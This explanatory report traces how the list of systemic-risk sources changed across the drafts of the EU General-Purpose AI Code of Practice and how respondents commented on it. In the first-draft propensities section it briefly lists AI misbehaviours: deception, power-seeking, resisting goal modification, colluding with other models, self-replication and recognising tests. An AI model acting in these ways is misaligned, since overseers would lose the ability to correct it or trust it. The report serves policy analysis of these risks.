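# How the list of systemic-risk sources changed across the drafts of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

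## The legal duty to name sources of systemic risk, and who wrote the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It is meant for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, and place them on the European Union market. The final text was published on 10 July 2025 in three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. According to the European Commission's web page for the Code, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the third chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies whose models fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk.

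Appendix 1.3 of that chapter lists sources of systemic risk, meaning factors that might lead to large-scale harm. It sorts them into three groups, covering what a model can do, what it tends to do, and the conditions around it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that sign the Code (its signatories) have to consider these sources when they identify a model's risks. Changing a few words in the list can therefore alter what signatories examine. Between the first draft in November 2024 and the final text, the drafters removed "dangerous" from two headings and renamed the third group.

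### Which models the duty covers

The Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before market launch. A provider is a company, person or public body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, for money or for free.

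Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because they damage, or can be expected to damage, public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises whenever a stronger model comes out.

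This wording ties systemic risk to capabilities, but two of the three groups in Appendix 1.3 are not capabilities. A model's tendency to invent facts, or its connection to the internet, can count as a source of systemic risk. On a strict reading, though, the risk itself must be specific to what the most advanced models can do.

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, published online by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, a model can be classed as having systemic risk in two ways. First, it may have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Second, the European Commission may designate it as having equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the number of users and access to tools, as it notes in its questions and answers. The Commission must adjust the computing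 threshold when better hardware or algorithms make that necessary. Laura Caroli put the number of models in this class at "only a handful" in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis of the first draft for the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Why the Code contains a list of sources

Three provisions connect the Code to the sources of systemic risk, and they differ in legal force. Article 55(1)(b), as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, directly requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, "including their sources", whether the risks stem from the model's development, release or use. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, including to providers that never signed the Code.

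Article 56(2)(c) instructs two public bodies, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models from within the Commission, and the AI Board, where the member states sit. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the article, they "shall aim to ensure" that codes of practice cover the type and nature of the systemic risks, "including their sources, where appropriate". The European Commission's *Recital 116* page explains the purpose most fully. Codes are meant to contribute to a Union-wide "risk taxonomy" of the types, nature and sources of systemic risk. A recital explains the aim of an EU law but imposes no duty by itself.

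The Code has a list because of the law, but the law leaves the list's contents largely to the drafters. None of the 68 definitions in Article 3 covers a risk source, a propensity or an affordance, and the word "capabilities" has no definition of its own. Recital 110 hints at some candidates, as CSIS noted.

The drafters' choices matter to providers because Article 55(2) lets them rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Act relies on harmonised standards in most other fields. Caroli argued that this route was too slow for general-purpose models because the rules had to apply within twelve months, and AI safety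 was a young field in which few companies had settled practices to write down.

An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 did not change this arrangement. The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page does not amend the definitions of systemic risk and high-impact capabilities, or Articles 51 and 55. In Article 56, it replaces only paragraph 6, which covers how the Commission assesses codes.

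### Risk, source and harm

Article 3(2) defines a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In the Code, a risk source is a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or in combination with others. For example, a loose carpet on a staircase is a risk source, a broken hip is a harm, and the risk is how likely such a fall is, combined with how bad it would be. The carpet may lie loose for years without anyone falling, but it becomes more dangerous when the light on the landing fails, which is a second source. Sources are useful largely because a provider can look for them before any harm has happened.

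The drafters' three groups rest on three terms:

- A **capability** is something a model is able to do. Planning over a long horizon is one: the model can break a month's project into steps and carry them out in order.
- A **propensity** is something a model is inclined to do. A model that invents a court case when a lawyer asks for a precedent has a propensity to produce false statements.
- An **affordance** is something that the model's setting lets it do or lets people use it for. With access to an email account, a model can send a message that the same model could otherwise only draft.

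Testers look for capabilities by trying to get the model's best performance, and for propensities by watching what it ordinarily does. Affordances lie partly outside the model, in the tools and users around it, and the provider may control only some of these. This is one reason the third group was the hardest to name.

### The drafters and their channels

The AI Office organised the work but did not write the Code itself. Its task under Article 56(1), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, is to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice. According to Caroli, the Office first leaned towards a closed process and opened it up after public and political pressure. In July 2024, the European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) invited model providers, other companies, civil society, rightsholders and academics to join a plenary. It also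 announced independent chairs, whose job would be "synthesising submissions from the consultation and plenary participants".

Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Caroli reported that more than two-thirds of the participants were academics and individual experts, while 21 percent came from industry and 4 percent from model providers.

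The plenary split into four working groups. Working Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three dealt only with models that carry systemic risk: Working Group 2 with risk assessment, Working Group 3 with technical mitigation and Working Group 4 with governance. The AI Office selected thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to lead the groups, based on their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests in the matter. All thirteen signed the opening statement of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Working Group 2 was responsible for the list of risk sources. Matthias Samwald chaired it, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs.

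After each draft, participants could send the chairs written comments, and they could speak or answer polls in working group meetings. The chairs also met representatives of the member states and of the European Parliament. Providers also had their own workshops with the chairs because they were the "main addressees" of the Code, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. The draft drew on both that workshop and the opening consultation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Caroli expected the workshops to have the frankest exchanges, and two campaign groups later complained, in a report that Euronews (2025) covered, that technology companies had "enjoyed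 structural advantages".

The four texts followed one another within eight months:

| Text | Published | Written comments due |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | none |

The Act had set 2 May 2025 as the date for a finished Code, so the final text came nearly ten weeks late. In the early rounds, the chairs had only three weeks between the close of comments on the first draft and the publication of the second. In the opening statement of the European Commission's second draft, they wrote that they had concentrated on clarifications and added detail, and warned that an unchanged passage might be one they had not yet reached. An unchanged passage is therefore weak evidence that the chairs had considered a comment and rejected it.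 In the same statement, they wrote that besides the comments, they were "principally guided" by the provisions of the Act and also influenced by legal advice from the AI Office.

### Which comments the public can read

The opening consultation closed on 18 September 2024 with 427 submissions. The survey on the first draft received 354 and the survey on the second received 336, according to the chairs' statement in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Most of what respondents wrote about risk sources is hard to access, for reasons that differ by round.

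The Commission had told respondents to the opening consultation that it might publish their contributions. The law scholar Michael Veale requested all of them in January 2025 but later narrowed his request to 15 documents. His correspondence with the Commission, *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, is on a public website for such requests. It shows that the Commission sent the survey answers without the files respondents had uploaded with them. Veale objected that in many cases those files were the entire substance of the response, and he appealed in September 2025. Robert Gorwa, of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, made a similar request and narrowed it to 22 documents from model providers. In his correspondence, *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, the Commission replies with two batches of files. A few respondents published their answers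 themselves. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, put its answer online as *Multi-stakeholder consultation future-proof AI Act*.

The survey on the first draft had a stricter rule. In the blank form, the European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), the AI Office promised to keep responses confidential. The form still shows what participants could say about the list. Sub-Measure 6.3, "Sources of systemic risks", had its own questions. Respondents chose one of four ratings, from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". They could explain the rating, suggest improvements and propose a performance indicator, each in at most 500 characters, or roughly eighty words. The questions on transparency and copyright mostly allowed 2,000 characters. Anyone with a longer argument about risk sources had to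 upload it as a separate document.

The AI Office had to keep replies confidential, but some respondents published their own. ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, published its answers on the first draft. For the second draft, the AI Office split the survey by working group, so a published reply may not cover systemic risk at all. COMMUNIA (2025), for example, replied on the form for Working Group 1, which covered transparency and copyright. The minutes of the provider workshops went to plenary participants and not to the general public, under an arrangement described in the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

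Tracing a change in the list to a comment therefore depends heavily on replies that respondents chose to publish, and those respondents are unlikely to be typical. A match between such a reply and the next draft shows that somebody asked for the change before the chairs made it, but not that this request led them to make it. Dozens of confidential replies may contain the same point, a provider may have raised it in a workshop, or the AI Office's lawyers may have suggested it.

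## The first draft, November 2024: dangerous capabilities, dangerous propensities and context

The list of sources first appeared in Measure 6.3 of the EU AI Office's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which the chairs called "light in detail". Measure 6 set out a taxonomy of systemic risks that covered their types, nature and sources. Signatories would commit to "draw from" it when assessing and mitigating risks. The chairs said the taxonomy was not exhaustive and would change as science and society changed.

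Of the three parts, 6.1 bound signatories most strongly. Under it, signatories "will treat" six things as systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control over powerful autonomous models; the automated use of models for AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The wording for the sources in 6.3 was weaker, with signatories asked only to "consider" the listed items "particularly relevant". The chairs also used "consider" in 6.2, for eight dimensions of a risk's nature, such as whether anyone intends the harm and how fast it unfolds. The sources therefore mattered mostly through later measures, which set out how signatories had to deal with them.

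### A definition close to ISO 31000

The chairs defined sources of risk, which they also called "factors of risks" and "drivers of risks", as elements that "alone or in combination give rise to risks". An element could be an event, a component, or a person together with their intentions or activities.

The wording closely follows the international standard ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), which defines a risk source as any element that "alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk". A note in the standard adds that an event can also be a risk source. The chairs did not cite the standard, but the shared phrases suggest that they probably based their wording on it or on a text that copied it.

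One such text, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024), came out in October 2024, shortly before the draft. It is a catalogue written for drafters of codes and standards to copy from, and it uses ISO's definition of a risk source word for word. It pairs that definition with the AI Act's definition of risk, which concerns only harm, whereas ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good. The chairs made the same pairing by asking readers to interpret the taxonomy in light of Article 3(2). As Gipiškis and colleagues point out, this pairing places sources before harms in the causal chain.

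The chairs dropped ISO's words "has the potential to", which, taken literally, narrows the definition. A loose carpet in an empty house has the potential to give rise to a risk, but it gives rise to none until somebody moves in. The practical difference is small, because risk already involves probability. The chairs also restored the sense of possibility when they introduced capabilities and propensities as things that "may cause systemic risk".

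The chairs' examples are more confusing. They put "model theft or widespread cyber vulnerabilities" in brackets after the word "risks", which suggests that both are examples of risks, but model theft also appears further down as a source. Either the brackets are in the wrong place or the chairs saw model theft as both a risk and a source of risk.

### The lists that the chairs could draw on

The chairs did not say where individual items came from. In their conclusion, they named only general inputs: the consultation, the provider workshop, several international agreements, the work of standards bodies and, "most importantly, the AI Act itself". The agreements included the G7 Code of Conduct, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the Bletchley Declaration. Tracing an item therefore means comparing its wording with older lists, three of which are especially close.

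Recital 110, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, names conditions that influence systemic risks, including a model's reliability, fairness, security, autonomy, access to tools, modalities and release strategy, and the potential to remove its guardrails. It also lists concerns from international approaches, such as CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, and harmful bias.

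Annex XIII sets out criteria to guide the Commission when it designates models. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, these include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the computing power used for training, the number of business users and end-users, and the model's "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks, its level of autonomy and scalability". The criteria measure how powerful and widespread a model is but do not describe how it might do harm.

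The AI Office's consultation form from the summer of 2024 is the missing step between the Act and the draft. A completed copy from the Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis (2024) shows that Question 11 offered respondents eight sources of systemic risk:

- the model's level of autonomy;
- its adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks;
- the tools it can use;
- the modalities it handles, such as text, images or video, especially new or combined ones;
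- the way the provider releases and distributes it;
- the possibility of bypassing or disabling its guardrails;
- the amount of computation used for training;
- the data set used for training.

Respondents could tick any of these, propose others and comment in up to 700 characters. In its comment, Homo Digitalis asked for coverage of adverse human rights impacts that a company may cause or contribute to, which are harms more than sources of risk.

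Six of the eight sources reappear in the draft, which leaves out computation and data. In the form, the AI Office had described computation as an approximation for capabilities and data as a factor influencing them, so the chairs may have had less need for either once they listed capabilities directly. One of their drafting principles was also to avoid "the unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics", though they did not say that this was why they left the two out.

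The word "dangerous" appears in none of the three lists. The AI Office used the word "affordances" in the form, where it explained tool access as access to databases, web browsers "and other affordances in its environment", so it was using the term before the chairs started work in October 2024. The form had no groups, and the division into capabilities, propensities and context first appeared in the draft.

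### Dangerous model capabilities

Section 6.3.1 named sixteen capabilities in six bullet points. The chairs defined none of them, so the explanations here give the usual meanings.

| Wording in the first draft | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offensive capabilities, CBRN capabilities, and weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities | Finding and exploiting flaws in software; helping someone make or use weapons of mass destruction; helping someone obtain weapons or spread them |
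| Autonomy, scalability, adaptability to learn new tasks | Working without step-by-step instructions; doing much more work when given more resources; picking up skills for unfamiliar tasks |
| Self-replication, self-improvement, and ability to train other models | Copying itself onto other computers; raising its own performance; producing new models |
| Persuasion, manipulation, and deception | Changing what people believe or do by argument, by exploiting their weaknesses, or by creating false impressions |
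| Long-horizon planning, forecasting, and strategising | Carrying out plans with many steps; predicting events; choosing moves in view of what others will do |
| Situational awareness | Recognising that it is a model, and whether it is in a test or in real use |

Seven of the sixteen have a close match in the Act. Autonomy, scalability and adaptability come from Annex XIII, though the draft changes their order and omits the word "distinct". Recital 110 covers offensive cyber capabilities, CBRN weapons, self-replication and the training of other models. Much of the rest resembles a table in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published eighteen months earlier. The table also uses the term "dangerous capabilities". Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper, later became a chair and a vice-chair, but neither belonged to Working Group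 2, which was responsible for the list.

The heading "dangerous capabilities" changed the status of the items taken from Annex XIII. In the Act, adaptability is a neutral sign of a powerful model, and it is close to the competence across a wide range of tasks that makes a model general-purpose. The first draft listed it as dangerous, together with nerve agents and nuclear weapons. On that reading, every model covered by this part of the Code would have had at least one dangerous capability because it was general-purpose.

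Directly under the heading, the chairs wrote that "many of these capabilities are also important for beneficial uses", but they did not say which. Planning is an obvious example, since a company that buys a coding assistant wants it to finish long tasks. Another is the ability to find software flaws, which helps a security team repair them as much as it helps an intruder exploit them.

The heading and the concession are strictly compatible. The chairs explained dangerous capabilities as those that "may cause systemic risk", and a useful capability can do that. But if "dangerous" means only that, the word adds nothing, because every source is on the list for giving rise to risk. In ordinary English the word means much more, and a provider would have had to apply it to its own product in a document for the regulator.

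### Dangerous model propensities

The chairs described propensities as "model characteristics beyond capabilities that may cause systemic risk", and gave seven bullet points:

- "Misalignment with human intent and/or values": the model pursues something other than what people want from it.
- "Tendency to deceive": the model misleads people in practice, and not only when a tester tries to make it do so.
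- "Bias": the model treats groups of people unequally or gives a slanted picture.
- "Confabulation": the model makes up facts and presents them as true.
- "Lack of reliability and security": the model performs unevenly, or attackers can easily subvert it.
- "'Goal-pursuing', resistance to goal modification, and 'power-seeking'": the model holds on to an aim, works against attempts to change it, and tries to gain resources or influence.
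- "'Colluding' with other AI models/systems to do so": several models cooperate towards such ends.

The last bullet point makes sense only as a continuation of the one before it, which suggests the chairs split a single entry late in the drafting. They also put quotation marks around "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and "colluding", perhaps because the terms sound like human motives.

Three of the entries draw on Recital 110. It mentions alignment with human intent, to which the chairs added "and/or values". It also names reliability, fairness and security in neutral terms, and the chairs restated these as defects, namely bias and a lack of reliability and security. The Act's two lists have no counterpart to confabulation, a tendency to deceive, or the entries on goals, power and collusion. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended tests for power-seeking, resistance to shutdown and collusion,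 which are close to the last two.

The chairs defined the group by what it was not, so it included characteristics that are hard to call inclinations. For example, a model that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page has a security weakness, but nobody would normally call it inclined towards insecurity. "Goal-pursuing" is awkward because the consultation form had included the ability to pursue goals in its definition of autonomy, which made it a capability. Software that books a trip or fixes a program also has to pursue a goal to be useful, but the chairs did not mention beneficial uses for this group.

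### Model affordances and socio-technical context

The third group was the longest, with twelve items, and the only one without "dangerous" in its heading. The chairs wrote that these factors "may influence" systemic risk, which is more cautious than the "may cause" they used for capabilities and propensities. "Influence" probably comes from Recital 110, which states that systemic risks "are influenced by" tool access, release strategies and similar conditions.

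Two of the items closely match the wording of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI within organisations. Its seven examples of risk sources include "lack of transparency and explainability" and "technology readiness" (ISO/IEC, 2023). Both are also risk sources in a related standard, according to the American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*.

| Item in the first draft | Meaning | Closest earlier wording |
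|---|---|---|
| Potential to remove guardrails | Users can strip out or bypass safety limits | Recital 110; consultation form |
| Access to tools (including other models) | The model can use a browser, a database or another model | Recital 110; Annex XIII; consultation form |
| Modalities (including novel and combined modalities) | The model takes in or produces text, images, sound or robot movements | Recital 110; Annex XIII; consultation form |
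| Release and distribution strategies | The provider offers the model as an online service, for example, or as a free download | Recital 110; consultation form |
| Human oversight | People can watch the model and step in | None in these lists |
| Model exfiltration | Someone steals or leaks the model | None in these lists |
| Number of business users and number of end-users | How widely companies and the public use it | Annex XIII |
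| Offence-defence balance | Whether the model helps attackers more than defenders, and how many capable attackers there are | Partly Recital 110 ("conditions of misuse") |
| Societal vulnerability or adaptation | How badly a society would suffer, or how well it has prepared | None in these lists |
| Lack of explainability or transparency | People cannot tell why the model produced a result | ISO/IEC 42001 |
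| Technology readiness | How mature the technology is for a given use | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Feedback loops in the use of data, model, and inferences | A model's outputs return as inputs or training data and reinforce its errors | None in these lists |

The feedback loops stand on a line of their own without a bullet point, another sign of haste.

The long heading reflects how mixed the group is. In a 2023 framework on its *All Science Papers* page, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research defines available affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that a system has. It sets them beside "absolute capabilities and propensities", so the three terms were already in use together. Access to tools fits this definition well, but the preparedness of a country's hospitals for an epidemic fits only the second half of the heading, "socio-technical context".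 A lack of explainability fits neither half well, because it is largely a property of the model itself.

The items also differ in whether they raise or lower risk. A lack of explainability raises it by definition. Human oversight normally lowers it, so the source of risk must be absent or weak oversight, but the chairs' list didn't say so. Technology readiness can do either. According to ISO/IEC, an immature technology brings unknown limitations, while a mature one can make people complacent. A provider would have had to decide for each of the twelve items whether more of it was good or bad.

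Providers also have much more control over some items on the list than others. A provider decides how to release a model and, at least in its own products, which tools to connect to it. It can take some steps to prevent theft, but it can do little about how many people want to misuse the model. It could, however, take that number into account when deciding what to release.

### Items that appear more than once

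The draft lists deception as a capability in 6.3.1 and as a tendency in 6.3.2. This is defensible, and arguably the best illustration of why the chairs separated capabilities from tendencies. A model may be able to write a convincing lie for a novelist and still be truthful with its users. The remedies also differ, because a provider can train a model to be honest without removing its understanding of how lies work. But the chairs applied this distinction only to deception. They listed manipulation only as a capability, although a model can also be more or less inclined to manipulate the people it talks to.

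The overlap between sources and types of risk is harder to defend. The chairs list cyber offence as a type of systemic risk in 6.1 and explain it as "risks related to offensive cyber capabilities". They also list cyber-offensive capabilities as a source in 6.3.1. CBRN threats and persuasion also appear in both. The chairs could have avoided this by naming harms in 6.1, such as a power grid failing after an attack, and listing capabilities only in 6.3.

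Of the types of systemic risk the chairs listed, the automated use of models for AI research and development is the most clearly misplaced. The chairs included it because it could greatly speed up AI development, "potentially leading to unpredictable developments" in the most advanced models. This explains how harm could arise but does not name a harm. Automated research looks like a source under the chairs' own definition, which includes activities among the elements that give rise to risk. The list of sources already included two related capabilities, self-improvement and the ability to train other models. The consultation form had no separate entry for automated research, and mentioned training other models only as an example under loss of control.

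The draft listed automated research as a type of systemic risk, and it said that every signatory "will treat" the listed types as systemic risks. If the draft had listed it as a source instead, it would have been one of many factors to consider, and a provider could have asked which harm it was supposed to lead to.

The section on the nature of risks also overlapped with the list of sources. One of its dimensions was a risk's origin, with "model capabilities" and "model distribution" as examples. These left out propensities, although the chairs gave propensities their own group a few lines later. The draft said the examples were not exhaustive, so this is more an omission than a contradiction.

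### What "dangerous" did in the operative text

The headings would have mattered little if the chairs had used "dangerous" only there. They repeated it in Measure 9, on risk analysis, where it determined part of what a provider had to do. The work was to go into a Safety and Security Framework, the document in which each provider sets out its policies for managing systemic risk. Take a hypothetical provider whose next model will be good at finding flaws in software:

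1. Under Sub-Measure 8.1, the provider picks out the systemic risks that are particularly relevant to its model, here cyber offence. It "may" also refer to other parts of the taxonomy, including the sources.
2. Under 9.1, it works out the pathways by which the model could produce that risk, and how probable each one is. A criminal might connect the model to a hacking tool and attack a hospital.
3. Under 9.2, it identifies and maps "potentially dangerous model capabilities, propensities, and other sources of risk" that may enable those pathways. It also provides an indicator for each, such as a score on a hacking test.
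4. Under 9.3, it sorts the "dangerous model capabilities" and "dangerous model propensities" that it has identified, along with the other sources, into tiers of severity. At least one tier must mark the point at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards.
5. Under 9.4, it estimates when it expects to develop a model that triggers the indicators.
6. Under Measure 12, it links each indicator or tier to safety and security mitigations.

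Treating a capability as dangerous could also raise a provider's costs, because the tiers affected outside assessment and reporting. For high tiers, the chairs wanted outside experts to validate important test results (Sub-Measure 10.3) and to assess risks and mitigations independently (Measure 17). The length, timing and outside scrutiny of a provider's reports on each model also depended on the indicators or tiers.

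The word "dangerous" limited which capabilities and propensities counted, but the chairs did not specify who was to decide what was dangerous. On one reading, they had already decided in 6.3.1 and 6.3.2, and every listed capability counted as dangerous. A provider would then have to assign a tier to its model's forecasting even if the model was only good at predicting electricity demand. On another reading, the provider had to judge whether forecasting was dangerous in its own model, and could leave it out if not. The requirement that a source must enable a pathway to an identified risk supports this narrower reading. The wording of sub-measures 9.2 and 9.3 does not settle the question, because a capability was "potentially dangerous" in the first and "dangerous" in the second, and nobody was required to establish in between that it was dangerous.

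The third group went through the same process under the name "other sources of risk", with no such filter. Sources were therefore placed in tiers with or without the adjective, and the chairs could have removed it without exempting anything. Some contextual items would have been very hard to place, though. A provider could set tiers for the number of users by choosing thresholds, but it is less clear what it would write for the severity of societal vulnerability, which varies by country and which its own tests cannot measure.

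In a box of open questions below Sub-Measure 9.3, the chairs asked what the tiers should be and whether a standard for them was already forming. They also asked whether "severity" was the right word, since the Act uses it for one of the two components of risk. In that sense, severity describes harms, so a capability such as long-horizon planning cannot be severe, at least until someone specifies the harm it might lead to.

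## Comments on the first draft's taxonomy, November and December 2024

Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, until noon on 28 November 2024. Many had less time in practice, because the working groups discussed the draft only in the week of 18 to 22 November, as CSIS noted. Anyone who waited for those discussions to end had three and a half working days left to write. Each organisation could submit only one answer, so its representatives in different working groups had to agree on a text first. When the second draft came out, CCIA Europe (2024), a trade association for technology companies, urged the Commission to give people "sufficient time to submit comments".

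The survey asked more about types of risk than about their sources. In the European Commission's blank form, respondents could rate Measure 6 as a whole and each of its three parts. For the types of risk in 6.1, the AI Office added three questions: what makes a risk systemic, which risks the chairs should add first, and how to treat AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who have not consented. It added none for the sources in 6.3, such as whether "dangerous" was the right word, and respondents could not rate the three groups of sources separately.

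Long arguments about risk sources also had little chance of reaching the chairs. In the European Commission survey, the AI Office asked respondents to repeat the content of any uploaded document in the short text boxes, so that the chairs would "engage with the content". This request appears in the copy filled in by ACT, the association for app developers.

The survey received 354 submissions. At least eight comments are public, in full or in summary. They come from two trade associations, a company that hosts AI models, three civil society groups, a committee of computing professionals and a pair of policy experts. None comes from a large model provider such as OpenAI or Google.

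Caroli, writing for CSIS, had expected civil society to push for stricter measures and providers to call them too burdensome, but opinion on the taxonomy divided differently. CDT Europe, a Brussels organisation that defends human rights in technology policy, thought the chairs paid too much attention to catastrophic risks. Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, and Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a US research centre, gave the clearest support for keeping those risks. In *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, they argued that "less is more" when defining systemic risks, but they kept nearly all of the catastrophic ones.

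### Requests about the list of sources

Three respondents asked for specific changes to 6.3, and each wanted something different.

The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for people who work in computing, responded through its European policy committee (ACM Europe TPC). In *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), the committee called the entry on long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising "quite a generic term". It said that companies commonly use machine learning to forecast demand and that the risk is low. It asked the chairs to "better qualify when these capabilities should be considered a dangerous model capability", but did not ask them to delete the entry or the word "dangerous".

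In a footnote, ACM Europe TPC added that any assessment of such capabilities should consider the role of a human in the loop, a person who can check or stop what the model does. This would have linked the first group of sources to the third, where the chairs had listed human oversight. Forecasting might then count as dangerous in a model that trades on its own predictions, but not in one that drafts orders for a manager to approve.

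The chairs had a partial answer to the committee, since they had limited the group to capabilities that "may cause systemic risk". A supermarket's sales forecast will not cause such risk, but a provider cannot tell from the phrase at what point forecasting would.

ACT asked the chairs to leave out of the list every source that was not "foreseeable and reasonably related to the intended use cases" of the AI in question, arguing that including "hypothetical or unlikely edge use cases" serves no public interest. It gave nearly the same answer for Measure 6 as a whole, for 6.1 and 6.2, and for most of the measures on risk analysis.

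Because ACT's wording joined its two conditions with "and", it would have let providers skip CBRN capabilities. No provider intends its model to help anyone make a nerve agent, so these capabilities would fail the second condition however foreseeable the misuse was. With "or", the request would have been moderate, since a provider could have skipped only those sources that were both unforeseeable and unrelated to any intended use. It is unclear how much the limit would have helped the small firms ACT spoke for, because most of them build on other companies' models and this part of the Code applied only to the few providers of the most advanced ones.

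In its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024), ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, proposed adding model concentration and model homogeneity to the third group of sources. According to ALLAI, its president, Catelijne Muller, was an expert member of the working groups and wrote the comments with Alice Teilhard de Chardin. ALLAI argued that fewer and larger models now support a growing number of applications, so a fault in one model spreads to everything built on it. If most banks screened loan applications with the same model, for example, a person it wrongly rejected would have few other banks to turn to.

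Both items fit the chairs' definition of a source well, because concentration harms nobody by itself but makes other faults worse. However, ALLAI also asked the chairs to list "model concentration and homogeneity" as a type of risk in 6.1, which repeated the overlap between risks and sources already present throughout the draft. A provider would also have found concentration hard to measure. It knows its own number of customers, which the draft already listed as a source, but concentration also depends on how many customers its competitors have.

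ALLAI also asked for a formal channel through which the public could report sources of systemic risk as well as incidents. A user who noticed that a model had become deceptive or unexpectedly persuasive could then report it before any harm occurred.

None of the three asked the chairs to name another capability.

### Requests about the list of risks

The types of risk in 6.1 drew many more requests. Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and data sets, made the most sweeping one. It set out its objections on 12 December, a week before the second draft, in *EU AI Act* (2024), a summary of its submission. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked for much less.

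| Respondent | Change requested to the types of risk |
|---|---|
| ACM Europe TPC | Remove the automated use of models for AI research and development |
| ACT | Include only foreseeable risks that are reasonably related to intended uses |
| ALLAI | Add job displacement and loss of skills; model concentration and homogeneity; environmental impact; large-scale unfair competition; providers becoming "too big to fail"; loss of human agency and autonomy; and broad impact on a fundamental right |
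| Brundage and Ball | Keep only risks that developers can measure before release, which in their view covered all six except large-scale discrimination; add others only if truly extreme, such as the equivalent of over $10 billion in damage |
| CAIDP | Name "fundamental rights violations at scale" |
| CDT Europe | Delete "large-scale" and "illegal" from the entry on discrimination and cover all highly consequential decisions; add sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, invasions of privacy and mass surveillance; order the list from least to most speculative, or state that the order is random |
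| Hugging Face | Rebuild the list around mechanisms, for example unsuitable deployment in critical settings, information security problems that come with scale, and a drastic increase in abuse |

BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, named no particular risk or source in the summary of its submission. It asked for risk assessments and audits to be voluntary and proportionate. The chairs could not have made risk assessment voluntary, because Article 55 of the Act requires it for models with systemic risk.

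The main dispute was about evidence. CDT Europe called the draft's priorities "backwards". The chairs had put cyber offence and CBRN weapons at the top of the list, although in its view nobody had clearly shown that current or imminent models made those dangers much greater than existing technology already did. They had put discrimination last and described it narrowly, despite extensive research on bias in existing models. Privacy appeared only among further examples that signatories might consider. CDT Europe accepted that risk depends on severity as well as probability, and asked the chairs to weigh the two openly.

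Hugging Face also suggested that the list came from topics already covered in several large developers' safety frameworks, because the chairs could expect those developers to agree to it. The company thought this shut out smaller developers and outside groups, whose concerns had not shaped the frameworks. Brundage and Ball counted a similar overlap in the list's favour. They argued that the risks they wanted to keep all featured in existing voluntary commitments, so there was a growing body of practice for measuring them and the work would stay manageable.

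A lack of past incidents is weaker evidence than CDT Europe and Hugging Face suggested. Nobody can document harm from a capability that models do not yet have, and the chairs wanted a Code that would suit models released in 2025 and later. But the same reasoning could justify listing almost any imaginable catastrophe, so CDT Europe's request for an explicit weighing was fair.

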